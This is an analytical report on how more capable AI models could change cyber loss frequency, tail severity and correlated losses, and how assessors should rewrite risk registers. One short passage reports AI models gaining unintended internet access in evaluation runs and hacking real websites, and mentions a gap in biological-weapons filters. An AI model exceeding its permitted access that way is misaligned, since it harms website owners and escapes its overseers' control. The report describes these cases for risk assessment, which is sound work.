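Skilled labour limits how far criminals can pursue an intrusion. A crew with access to 20 companies may have enough people to search only two of the networks thoroughly, which includes finding the backups and working out which systems each victim most needs. It may sell its access to the other 18 or settle for a quick, small theft from each. If AI agents could do this work, the crew could pursue all 20. Large losses could become up to ten times as common, even if the worst possible loss stayed the same. As with the two kinds of attack in the matrix example, this increase counts as higher likelihood only if the assessor lists thorough intrusions separately.

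Some evidence suggests that labour matters less than this. Maillart and Sornette inferred from the relationship between theft size and organisation size that, once a thief is inside, stealing many records takes little more effort than stealing a few. Experts in the SaferAI study made a similar point about small firms, whose networks rarely have internal barriers. Labour probably matters more in large, divided networks. The loss records described above do not distinguish intrusions run by AI agents from those run by people, so it remains conjecture that automation has already made intrusions more thorough.

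Automation could also let attacks outrun the response. A simple model shows how speed can change the tail index. Suppose that damage starts at m and grows at a rate g per day until the defenders remove the intruder, and that they have a constant chance of doing so, at a rate h per day. A loss exceeds x only if the intruder stays for at least ln(x/m)/g days. The chance of staying for t days is e^(−ht), so:

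chance that the loss exceeds x = e^(−h × ln(x/m)/g) = (m/x)^(h/g)

This is the Pareto formula with a = h/g. If damage grows by 10% a day and defenders remove intruders at a rate of 15% a day, the index is 1.5. If attackers' tools raise the growth rate to 11.5%, the index falls to 1.3, as in the third case. This 15% increase in the growth rate is enough to triple the number of losses above $100 million, unless defenders also speed up. Real damage cannot grow exponentially for long, because the victim has only so much to lose, so the model is more reliable on the direction of the effect than on its size.

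The observed gains in speed come at an earlier stage, when attackers exploit newly published flaws. Exploiting them sooner affects how often attackers get in, but does not show how quickly they do damage afterwards. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives a 56% rise in AI-driven attacks and a record average breach cost of $4.99 million, up 12%. Neither figure shows that faster attacks caused larger losses, because the first measures how often criminals use AI, and IBM attributes the higher cost to detection, escalation and lost business.

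Larger targets could become worth attacking as well. Suppose an attack on a large company takes $60,000 of skilled work and has a 1% chance of earning $5 million. The expected income is $50,000, so a rational criminal would not bother. If AI halves the cost of the work, the attack becomes profitable. This would have a greater effect on the tail than on the typical loss, as Cyentia Institute's figures for companies of different sizes show:

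| Victim's yearly revenue | Median loss | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $100 million | $357,000 | $9.1 million |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $467,000 | $12.3 million |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $1.8 million | $61.8 million |
| More than $10 billion | $2.2 million | $266.2 million |

The median rises about sixfold from the smallest group to the largest, and the 95th percentile rises 29-fold. Even a small shift toward larger targets could therefore raise average losses substantially. In claims data from NetDiligence (2025), large companies accounted for 2% of incidents but over half of the costs. If their share of incidents doubled to 4% and the average cost within each group stayed the same, the average cost per incident would rise by about half.

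So far, risk has shifted towards smaller firms. Between 2008 and 2024, according to the Cyentia Institute, the yearly chance of an incident more than doubled for firms with less than $100 million in revenue and fell for those with more than $100 billion. Cheaper attacks make small firms profitable targets too, and there are far more small firms than large ones. AI could plausibly shift attacks towards larger victims, but this remains conjecture.

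Even if none of these mechanisms matters, more attacks could still bring more extreme losses. An earlier edition of the same research, Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020), examined 103 of the largest losses from 2015 to 2019, with a median of $47 million. Most began with the same weaknesses as ordinary incidents, such as stolen passwords and unpatched flaws. This supports the first case, in which extreme losses are the unlucky results of common attacks. However, state-affiliated attackers were behind a fifth of the events, and their attacks may not increase along with ordinary crime.

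### How automation could make losses smaller

In the model above, defenders who remove intruders 15% faster cancel out a 15% gain in the attackers' speed. Allianz's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) reports that detection and response can cut the cost of a claim by a factor of 1,000, and that policyholders' decisions significantly influenced the size of over 80% of large claims. The factor of 1,000 is what a good response can achieve, not the average benefit.

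IBM (2025) found that organisations using AI and automation extensively in security had breach costs $1.9 million lower on average and dealt with breaches 80 days faster. In the 2026 edition, the saving was $1.93 million. These comparisons are between companies that chose different tools, and those that invest heavily in AI may also have better staff and backups. IBM also sells security products. According to a related IBM article (2026), many companies still use AI only after suspicious activity has appeared, so further gains may be possible. It is unknown whether defensive AI prevents the largest losses, because an average saving does not show whether small or large losses fell.

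When victims refuse to pay, ransomware becomes less profitable, but most of the damage remains. Most ransomware victims insured by Coalition already refuse to pay, and ending the remaining payments would cut the average loss by at most about a fifth. The remaining losses include recovery costs and lost business. In Verizon's claims data, business interruption had the highest median loss of any type, about $90,000, and the largest 2.5% of these losses were each almost $5 million or more.

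Widespread refusal could also change criminals' behaviour. Some might give up, which would lower the likelihood of attacks. Others might use automation to attack more victims, or do more damage to each victim to put pressure on it. Any effect on automated crime is still a guess, although the high refusal rate itself has been observed.

Finally, automation could add so many low-loss attacks that the average loss per attack falls. Suppose the invented sector suffers its original 20 attacks a year plus 70 automated ones that cause losses of $50,000 each. The total is 90 attacks, as in the first case, but the average loss falls by 74%, from $1 million to $261,000. Total expected loss rises by 17.5%, and the annual chance of a loss above $10 million stays at 11%, compared with 42% in the first case. An assessor therefore can't infer much about the tail from the number of attacks without knowing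 what kind were added.

The clearest real example is Coalition's recent rise in email compromise claims, which cost little on average. Small losses were already becoming more common for other reasons. Cyentia Institute found a growing cluster of them in the public record, mostly from accidental data disclosures, and suggests that new reporting rules brought them to light. An assessor could mistake such a change in reporting for a fall in severity.

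### Why a changed tail takes years to detect

In the invented sector, a rise from 20 to 90 attacks a year would be obvious within months, but a fall in the tail index from 1.5 to 1.3 would take longer to notice. A loss above $10 million occurs about once every eight years at the start and about once every four years with the heavier tail. Two such losses in five years would be unremarkable under either index.

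Using every loss helps, but detecting the change would still take years. Even an analyst who knew that the old index was exactly 1.5 and that every loss followed the Pareto formula would need about 190 attacks, or more than nine years of data, to have an even chance of detecting a fall to 1.3 at the usual 5% significance level. For an 80% chance, the analyst would need about 380 attacks, or 19 years, and the index would have to stay at 1.3 the whole time, even though AI models change every few months.

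Real analysts know less than this. Even with over 150,000 incidents in its database, Cyentia Institute tracked the 90th percentile over time because its estimates of the 95th were unreliable. Estimates are even more uncertain further out in the tail. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) fitted a power law to more than 150 events that each struck several insured organisations, measuring size by the number of victims. It estimated an index of 0.74 but could not rule out a log-normal distribution. It also estimated that an event 100 times the size of the largest in its data should occur about once in 206 years, but estimates from resampled data had a standard deviation of 621 years.

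Heavy tails also produce false alarms. Edwards and colleagues simulated their model, in which nothing changes over time, and the number of exposed records still rose by at least 282% in 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons. Jumps of that size had led some security companies to report that breaches were getting worse. One year of very high losses after the release of a more capable AI model would likewise be weak evidence that the tail had changed.

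Delays in reporting add to the wait. In the Advisen data, an average of 182 days passed between an incident and its first notice, and another 836 days before the incident entered the database. At that pace, a typical attack from late 2026 would not appear in the database until the second half of 2029. Insurance claims arrive sooner but take time to settle. Verizon left 2025 out of its yearly comparisons because 60% of that year's claims were still open.

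Pooling data from many industries would give an analyst more large losses to study, but it would also mix different risks. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) shows that both frequency and severity depend on the industry and the type of threat. If criminals moved from shops to hospitals, the share of large losses in the pooled data could change even if the severity of attacks on each stayed the same. An analyst can correct for this by comparing losses within the same industry and threat type, but each comparison then includes fewer large losses, so it again takes longer to collect enough data.

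## Attacks that hit many victims at once

The calculations for the invented sector have mostly treated attacks on different firms as independent. Real firms run the same software and buy from the same suppliers, so a single flaw can expose hundreds of them in the same week. Scoring each firm separately misses this, because two sectors can have identical matrices for every firm but very different amounts of harm in their worst years.

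### Two sectors with identical matrices

In the original example, each of 1,000 invented firms has a 2% yearly chance of a successful attack that costs $1 million. If the attacks are independent, the sector averages 20 victims a year, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of about 4.4. The number of victims is between 10 and 30 in nearly every year.

Now suppose that in one year out of 100, attackers find a flaw in software that half the firms share, and break into all 500. To keep each firm's overall chance at 2%, its chance in the other 99 years has to fall to 1.515%:

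99% × 1.515% + 1% × 50% = 1.5% + 0.5% = 2%

For simplicity, the bad year has no other attacks, and no firm knows in advance whether it will be in the exposed half.

| Invented sector | Independent attacks | Shared flaw in 1 year out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One firm's yearly chance of a successful attack | 2% | 2% |
| One firm's expected loss a year | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Average number of victims a year | 20 | 20 |
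| Standard deviation | 4.4 | 48 |
| Victims in an ordinary year | About 20 | About 15 |
| Victims in the bad year | None occurs | About 500 |
| Yearly chance of more than 50 victims | Below 1 in 100 million | 1% |

Each firm's matrix is the same in both sectors. But an insurer that covers all 1,000 firms and has $50 million to pay claims is almost certain to stay solvent in any given year in the first sector, while in the second it has a 1% chance each year of owing $500 million.

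The second sector also looks safer most of the time. An analyst with ten years of records would have a 90% chance of seeing no bad year, and would probably estimate each firm's risk at about 1.5% instead of 2%.

### The correlation between firms

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which for N firms with the same chance p is:

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Here r is the correlation between any two firms. It is 0 if attacks on them are independent and 1 if they always become victims in the same years. With r = 0, the variance is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 19.6. In the sector with the shared flaw it is about 2,344, so:

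r = (2,344/19.6 − 1)/999 ≈ 0.12

A correlation of 0.12 means that if attackers break into one firm, the chance that they also break into a second firm that year is about 14% instead of 2%. The formula multiplies r by 999, so even this small correlation makes the standard deviation 11 times as large.

Adding customers doesn't solve the insurer's problem. If attacks were independent, going from 1,000 firms to 10,000 would cut the standard deviation from 22% of the average to 7%, but with r at 0.12 it stays at about 240%.

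An assessor needs the scenario as well as the correlation, because the correlation doesn't show how bad the worst year could be. If one year in ten had about 165 victims and the other nine had about four each, the average would still be 20 and r would still be 0.12.

If AI makes the bad year twice as likely, one firm's yearly chance of being hit rises from 2% to about 2.5%, which is too small a change to alter its likelihood rating in many matrices. If AI instead lets attackers reach 800 firms in the bad year, that chance rises to 2.3%. A regulator that counts the campaign as one event would record the first change as a doubling of likelihood and the second as a rise in impact from $500 million to $800 million.

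### Correlation inside a firm

Bohme and Kataria (2006), in *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, distinguished correlation among the computers of one firm (internal) from correlation among different firms (global). An attack by an insider can disable many machines in one company but seldom affects others, so it has high internal and low global correlation. Internet worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, can spread within and between firms. Bohme and Kataria argued that internal correlation affects whether a firm wants insurance, and global correlation affects what an insurer has to charge.

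Internal correlation, the tendency of a firm's own computers to fail together, does appear in the firm's risk matrix. Suppose a firm has 100 computers, each with a 2% yearly chance of failing in an attack. If the failures are independent, the firm has an 87% chance each year of losing at least one computer and will almost never lose more than eight. If all the computers share one weakness and fail together, it has a 2% chance of losing all 100. The average loss is two computers a year in both cases, but correlation makes a loss less likely and more severe when it happens.

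Actuaries also distinguish between two causes of correlation across firms. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) uses "systematic" for risks from a common vulnerability, such as the flaw in the invented sector, and "systemic" for risks that spread by contagion from one organisation to another. It calls independent risks "idiosyncratic", and these are the ones that classical insurance mathematics handles well.

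### NotPetya and the CrowdStrike failure

The best-known correlated cyberattack began in June 2017, when attackers hijacked updates to an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used. The malicious software, NotPetya, looked like ransomware but destroyed data. It used a Windows flaw and stolen passwords to spread through company networks, and reached firms far from Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk lost up to about $300 million, and the drug maker Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers. The White House put total damage at more than $10 billion.

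Microsoft had released a fix for the Windows flaw three months earlier. But a firm that had installed it on 99% of its machines could still lose most of them, because NotPetya could collect passwords on one unpatched computer and use them to enter patched ones.

In July 2024, a similar pattern occurred without an attacker when the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, cites estimates that the crashes cost Fortune 500 companies alone over $5 billion. CyberCube, which models cyber catastrophes for insurers, estimated losses of up to $1.5 billion, according to *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026).

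A register that lists only attacks would omit the CrowdStrike failure, although AI could make such accidents more common. As AI helps people find more flaws, companies have to install fixes faster and with less testing. Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament that this could become a source of systemic risk even without malicious use.

### The argument against monoculture

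Security researchers argued against widespread reliance on the same software long before these events. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) compared the dominance of Microsoft Windows to farming a single crop. Windows then made up 94% of consumer operating software sold in the United States. Worms at the time spread fast because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers".

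Geer and colleagues distinguished between redundancy and diversity. A spare computer protects a firm against random breakdowns, but not against a worm that exploits a flaw both computers share. Protection against that kind of failure requires different software. They published through a trade association that had opposed Microsoft in its antitrust case, but their argument applies to any widely used product, not just Microsoft's.

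Software diversity makes a shared attack less severe but more likely, a drawback the farming analogy doesn't show. Suppose the 500 exposed firms in the invented sector used five programs, with 100 firms on each, and each program had its own 1% yearly chance of a disastrous flaw. A shared attack would strike in about 5% of years instead of 1%, but would usually have 100 victims instead of 500. The average number of victims would be the same, and the standard deviation would fall by more than half. Someone would also have to maintain five programs instead of one.

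### How AI could raise the correlation

AI can increase the number of victims most directly by speeding up attacks. In the past, a campaign often needed skilled people to adapt it to each victim, which gave other firms time to react. Suppose 500 firms share a flaw and close it after two weeks. A crew that can break into ten firms a week gets 20 victims. If AI agents let it break into 250 a week, it gets all 500, even though the flaw and the firms' response are the same.

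In the International Monetary Fund note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) consider this kind of scale effect a bigger worry for financial stability than new types of attack. According to the ESRB, current models can reportedly cut the time between the first use of a flaw and its widespread automated use from weeks to hours. They can also work out from a published fix which flaw it repairs, which puts every firm that has not yet installed the fix at risk at once.

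Cost limits attackers less than it used to. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, estimates that a full attack takes about 100 million tokens, the units of text that an AI model processes. That would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. Attacking all 500 exposed firms would therefore cost $2.5 million to $5 million with Mythos Preview, or $25,000 to $50,000 with the cheapest models. The cheapest models may fail more often, so 500 successful attacks with them could cost more.

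Criminals who use the same model might also find the same flaws and choose the same methods, so that separate groups attack the same firms in the same month. This is plausible, but none of the official assessments from 2026 measures how similar such attacks are.

AI systems can themselves be the shared weakness. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes a September 2026 RAND report on insuring AI, which lists several ways losses can accumulate. In a "universal attack", one technique works against many AI systems. In "common model dependency", a failure at one supplier reaches every customer. RAND also includes a "legal shock", which no security team could prevent, such as a court ruling that makes a widespread use of AI unlawful for many companies at once.

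A supplier can also become unavailable without a technical fault. The ESRB reports that Anthropic, citing US export controls, suspended all customers' access to models that selected organisations had been using to find flaws in critical software. Defenders who relied on those models all lost them at the same time.

AI-written code could also be a common cause, though this is more speculative. If many firms ask the same model to write a login page and it tends to repeat a mistake, their programs could share a flaw without sharing any code library. A list of each firm's software suppliers would not reveal the connection. How often this happens is unknown.

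### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Using several AI models reduces a firm's dependence on any one of them only if they fail on different problems, and research on question answering suggests that they often don't.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the answers of pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although neither company had disclosed a direct connection. More accurate models had more similar errors. If that pattern continues, better models will make fewer errors, but the remaining mistakes will be harder to catch with a second model.

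*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem with legal questions. The models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but a majority vote among them was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Some of this agreement may come from errors in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identifies 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. On one of them, all 37 gave the same answer, which would also happen if the answer key were wrong.

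Exams with fixed options also differ from searching software for flaws, so the percentages do not apply there. The effect on security could still be large. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10% of the flaws in a program. Together they miss 1% of the flaws if their misses are independent, but 5.5% if the correlation between their misses is 0.5, which makes the second reviewer much less useful than it appears.

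### Shared defences and tailored attacks

The same uniformity helps defenders, because one fix can protect everyone who uses a product. Aldasoro and colleagues found that monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) gives Mozilla's figure of 423 fixes in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. The two increases are probably measured against different baselines.

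Similar models could even favour defenders. If attackers and software makers use models with the same strengths and blind spots, the makers will already have fixed many of the flaws that attackers find. This protects only firms that install the fixes, and the makers have to hear about the flaws first. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had identified 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software but had disclosed only 1,596 to its maintainers.

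Individual firms also have too little reason to pay for this work. Suppose a search for flaws would halve the invented sector's chance of a bad year, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. One firm's yearly chance of a successful attack would fall from 2% to about 1.76%, saving it around $2,400 a year, while the whole sector would save $2.4 million. If the search cost $100,000 a year, no firm would buy it alone, although the sector would get back 24 times the cost. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that firms may underinvest in finding and disclosing flaws when many share the same code or supplier, and recommend coordinated scanning.

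AI could also make attacks less alike. The ESRB expects attackers to use AI to adapt their tools to individual institutions. If each break-in relies on a weakness specific to the victim, successful attacks should be less correlated, even if there are more of them. Adrian and colleagues note that AI is less effective against bespoke systems, which would limit this effect, but they add that institutions with custom software from small vendors often wait longer for fixes.

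So AI could raise or lower r, and there isn't yet enough data to say which effect is larger. The case for a rise is stronger in the short term, because attackers can use a new flaw immediately while firms still have to test and install the fix. The ESRB likewise expects attackers to have the advantage in the short to medium term and defenders to benefit more in the long run.

### What regulators and insurers said in 2026

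The Bank of England set out three scenarios. In the best case, defenders stay ahead, and the main burden is constant patching and a growing reliance on a few AI suppliers. In the worst case, the number of known but unfixed flaws rises sharply and attackers exploit similar weaknesses at several institutions at once. In the middle scenario, large firms improve their own defences, but a failure at a shared supplier still disrupts many of them. Scoring only each firm's own defences would miss most of the danger in that scenario.

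Correlation can also increase the damage to each victim. The Bank of England warns that suppliers may be unable to help all their affected clients at once. If this shortage of help doubled the cost per victim in the invented sector's bad year, the sector would lose $1 billion instead of $500 million. A firm's average loss per attack would rise from $1 million to $1.25 million, even though the attackers had become no better at causing harm.

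Bailey wrote that the Bank's cyber stress tests would probably need to give more weight to simultaneous disruption at many firms and across technology supply chains. The ESRB raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to the MFSA's *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (2026), a notice from Malta's financial regulator. Neither body published probabilities for its scenarios, and the ESRB states that its three scenarios imply no likelihood. The scenarios are useful for testing whether a bank could cope, but they cannot be used to rate likelihood in a risk matrix.

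The US Federal Reserve warned in September about shared cloud, software and service providers, but it and two other banking regulators had seen no material impact on the financial sector from the threats it described, according to eWEEK's *Fed Warns AI Can Chain Cyber Exploits* (2026). This is weak evidence that the risk of a rare event has not risen, because even if the yearly chance of one had gone from 1% to 5%, most years would still pass without one.

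A Federal Reserve survey is weak evidence in the other direction. Insurance Business' *The Fed just doubled its AI risk warning* (2026) reports that the share of respondents who named AI as a risk to financial stability rose from 30% to 50% in six months. But the autumn survey had 23 respondents and the spring one had about 20, so the increase amounts to about three people. Some respondents were worried about share prices and debt as well as cyberattacks. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* cautions that respondents' views are not the Federal Reserve's own.

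Insurers call the build-up of losses from one event across many policies "accumulation". *AI turns cyber from a frequency story into an accumulation one* (Ford, 2026) describes AI's effect on cyber risk as a shift from frequency to accumulation. Ford is a vice president at CyberCube, which sells models of accumulation. CyberCube's September framework sorts AI losses into six families. One family, supply chain and dependency failure, can affect every user of a model at once. It covers compromised models, faulty connections to other software and outages in the computers that run a model.

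CyberCube drew up a grid for marking which of eleven types of insurance policy would cover each family, but left it blank because the answer depends on each insurer's wording. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM included an outage at a critical AI provider among four loss scenarios but likewise did not specify which policies would pay. An insurer could therefore estimate the number of victims correctly and still not know its own loss. If 500 customers lost access to the same AI model for a week, some might claim under cyber policies, others might claim under technology liability policies, and others might have no cover.

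## Writing a reassessment after a new model

When a more capable AI model comes out, an assessor can update the entry for the invented sector in seven steps. The steps work best in order, because a later change to the unit or the baseline alters every number that depends on it.

### 1. Fix the event, whose loss counts and the period

For the invented sector, one event is a successful attack on one firm, the losses counted are only those to the firms themselves, and the period is a year. A government would probably also count harm to customers and suppliers.

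If the unit changes between two assessments, the number of events and the average loss jump in opposite directions while the total stays about the same. A change of period is harder to spot. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, so an assessor who compares last year's five-year figure with this year's annual one will mistake the change of period for a large fall in likelihood.

Published forecasts of AI catastrophe often have this problem. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports his estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, and contrasts it with experts' 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. Part of the gap between 25% and 2% may come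 from the different events and periods, but a reader can't tell how much.

### 2. State the baseline and who has access

The assessor has to say whether the comparison is with no AI, with last year's models or with other models already on the market. Comparing each model only with the one before it hides a gradual rise. If five models in a row each raise the yearly loss by 40%, the loss ends up 5.4 times as large, which is the whole increase in the invented sector, yet each reassessment records only a modest change. The sign of this mistake is a run of entries that all show little change. The assessor can prevent it by also comparing each model with a fixed year.

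A new model changes only what people with access to it can do. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that Mowshowitz describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The company does not plan to release it. Unless someone steals Model 2, a firm has no reason to raise its ransomware estimates because of it, though the model may well affect the risks inside Anthropic. If every row in a risk register rises by the same amount after an announcement, the assessor has probably scored the capability without considering who can use it.

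A firm also can't take its ratings from the developer. Anthropic limited its February 2026 risk report to "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks", and Mowshowitz found it odd that the August report still left cyberattacks out of its core threats.

### 3. Estimate each factor as a range

Suppose experts think each of the four factors could be 1.5 times higher or lower than the central estimate:

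| Factor after the gain (invented) | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 67 | 100 | 150 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 4.5% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $1.2 million | $1.8 million |

Multiplying all the low values gives $21 million a year, and multiplying all the high values gives $547 million. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the range for the total is much narrower. On a logarithmic scale, four independent errors of equal size combine to twice the size of one, so the total could be higher or lower than $108 million by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25, which gives a range of $48 million to $243 million. But if the experts have misjudged the AI model itself, all four estimates will be wrong in the same direction, and the wider range better reflects the uncertainty.

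In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues suggest spending less effort on factors that AI can hardly change, such as a probability that was already very high. An assessor who leaves a factor unchanged for this reason should record the reason, so that readers can tell the old value was kept deliberately and not just left unchecked.

The old number is usually in the impact column. If the assessor raises the number of attacks to 90 but leaves the average loss at last year's $1 million, the total is $90 million instead of $108 million. An impact figure identical to last year's, with no newer evidence beside it, is a sign of this mistake.

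The opposite mistake is to count one gain on both axes. Suppose the evidence for a 3% success rate is that AI helps intruders get beyond the first computer. If the assessor also uses that evidence to raise the damage by half, to $1.8 million, the total becomes $162 million. A reviewer can catch this by looking for the same test result or incident under two factors. Sometimes one gain does affect both, but then each factor needs its own evidence.

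### 4. Give rare, severe losses their own row

With the Pareto distribution used earlier, the expected number of losses above $10 million rises about sixfold, from 0.12 to 0.72 a year. The increase in attacks multiplies the number by 4.5. The 20% increase in damage multiplies it by another 1.3, because some losses that would have fallen just short of $10 million now exceed it. A modest rise in average damage can therefore have a larger proportional effect on the number of very large losses than on the expected loss.

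The likelihood in this row has to be the likelihood of a loss that large, not of any attack. Multiplying each row's frequency by its impact can expose this mistake. Pairing all 90 attacks with a $10 million loss gives $900 million, more than eight times the sector's total expected loss, so the row must be wrong.

### 5. Add a year in which one flaw hits many firms

The estimates so far assume independent attacks, so the assessor adds a separate scenario in which one shared flaw exposes hundreds of firms. No data establish its probability, so the assessor uses a range. In the invented sector, the yearly chance is 0.5–2% before the capability gain and 0.5–5% after it, with 200–500 victims before and 200–800 after. The low ends stay the same because AI might help defenders as much as attackers.

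With losses of $1 million per victim before the new model and $1.2 million after, the expected loss from this scenario goes from $1–10 million a year to $1.2–48 million. The ranges overlap, so the assessor can say that the plausible worst case has grown but not that the risk has definitely risen.

Assessors often leave this scenario out because they have no data for it, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero. A risk register has this gap if no row lists a supplier, program or AI model that many firms share. Averaging the scenario with ordinary attacks is no better, because the resulting victim count matches neither a normal year nor a bad one.

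### 6. Account for defenders' use of AI

Defenders' AI could make attacks less likely to succeed, for example by finding flaws before attackers do, or it could reduce the damage by detecting intruders sooner. The assessor should say which factor a tool changes and how many firms use it.

An assessor can easily subtract the same defence twice. If the 3% success rate comes from attacks on firms that already use AI to detect intruders, it already reflects the benefit of that defence. Cutting it by a third for "AI-assisted detection" gives 2%, the old success rate, and a yearly loss of $72 million, which is too low. A deduction for a tool that the firms in the data already had is a sign of this mistake. Leaving defenders out altogether, as the SaferAI team deliberately did, makes the estimate too high.

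### 7. State what evidence would reopen the assessment

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends that organisations define triggers for a new assessment, such as a major model update or a newly discovered exploit, and name the person responsible for starting it.

The triggers for a reassessment should depend on how quickly evidence arrives. At 90 attacks a year, the invented sector would expect 22 or 23 a quarter. If that rate held, a count below 13 or above 32 would occur by chance in less than one quarter in 20, so either is a good reason to reopen the estimate of frequency. Losses above $10 million need different triggers because the sector would average less than one a year. The assessor could reopen that row after a public test in which an AI model takes over a large, segmented network, or after any campaign that hits more than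 50 firms.

Failed safeguards should count too, such as the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters that Constantin reported.

A trigger works only if someone watches for it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs and hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company noticed only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. Assessments also go out of date while people write them. The August report, for example, covered events only up to 15 July.

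### The invented sector before and after

The table shows the finished reassessment next to the ratings from a matrix whose bands each cover a factor of ten. The figures assume independent attacks and a tail index of 1.5, except in the shared-flaw year.

| Invented sector of 1,000 firms | Before | After | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks a year | 20 | 90 | Same band (10–100) |
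| Average loss per attack | $1 million | $1.2 million | Same band ($0.3–3 million) |
| Expected loss a year | $20 million | $108 million | Same cell |
| Yearly chance of a single loss above $10 million | 11% | 51% | Same band (10–100%) |
| Yearly chance of a single loss above $100 million | 0.4% | 2.3% | Up one band |
| Yearly chance of a shared-flaw year | 0.5–2% | 0.5–5% | Spans two bands |
| Total loss in a shared-flaw year | $200–500 million | $240–960 million | Spans two bands |

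The chance of a loss above $10 million has risen from roughly one in nine to slightly more than even. But a manager who saw just the matrix would conclude that the only change was a higher chance of losses above $100 million.

### Bands for likelihood and severity

Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, to general-purpose AI. An assessor starts from a property of the system, such as a capability or a kind of access, and traces the steps by which it could harm society. In a simplified case:

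chance of harm = chance that the capability exists × chance that someone misuses it, if it exists × chance that the misuse causes harm

Test results help the assessor estimate how likely individual steps are. If testers get past a safety filter 30% of the time, that is partial evidence of how likely an attacker is to get past it. The assessor then picks one of nine likelihood levels and one of six severity levels, and a table gives the risk level for that pair, from 0 to 9. Most of the likelihood levels cover a factor of ten. The severity levels begin at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with equivalents in money and other kinds of harm.

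The severity levels are much wider than the likelihood levels, especially near the top. An attack that would kill 4 million people could become 50 times as deadly without changing severity level, but becoming 50 times as likely would normally raise its likelihood by at least one level. As with NIST's form, a capability gain is therefore more likely to show up as higher likelihood than as higher severity. The money column also needs checking before use, because it mostly equates one death with $10 million but at the fourth level lists 40,000 deaths beside $40 billion instead of $400 billion.

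The framework gives a loss above $10 million in the invented sector a risk level of 4 both before and after the gain. The shared-flaw year gets 4 or 5 both times. The summary would not show the fivefold rise in expected loss because it gives only the highest level for each part of the system. This is partly because the framework's scale has to cover dangers up to the collapse of civilisation. The framework's log of scenarios, evidence and assumptions would be more useful to this assessor than the final score.

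When assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, the framework keeps the highest estimate. This is sensible for deciding whether to release a model, because underestimating a catastrophe could do so much harm. But it is a poor rule for comparing two years, because a larger panel is more likely to include one very high estimate, so the rating can rise just because more people took part.

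Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the results involve subjective judgement and may not be perfectly reproducible. When they described the tool, it was an early version of a spreadsheet and still in its first user tests.

### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers set a risk tolerance before they see an assessment's results, because otherwise they can adjust the tolerance to fit. In aviation, the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The paper's example for AI is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set such limits, but that developers should state their own until regulators do.

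A developer then translates the tolerance into two measurements. A key risk indicator, such as a score on hacking tasks, is a proxy for the danger. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. Setting the tolerance and one indicator determines the other indicator.

Suppose the tolerance for the invented sector is a 25% yearly chance of a single loss above $10 million. That allows an expected 0.29 such losses a year, but the new model's test scores imply 0.72. The safeguards therefore have to stop 60% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Campos and colleagues would halt development until the safeguards can do this.

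The central estimate leaves no room for error. If the true chance of success were 4.5%, the top of the experts' range, the safeguards would have to stop 73%. The EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers' thresholds often lack one.

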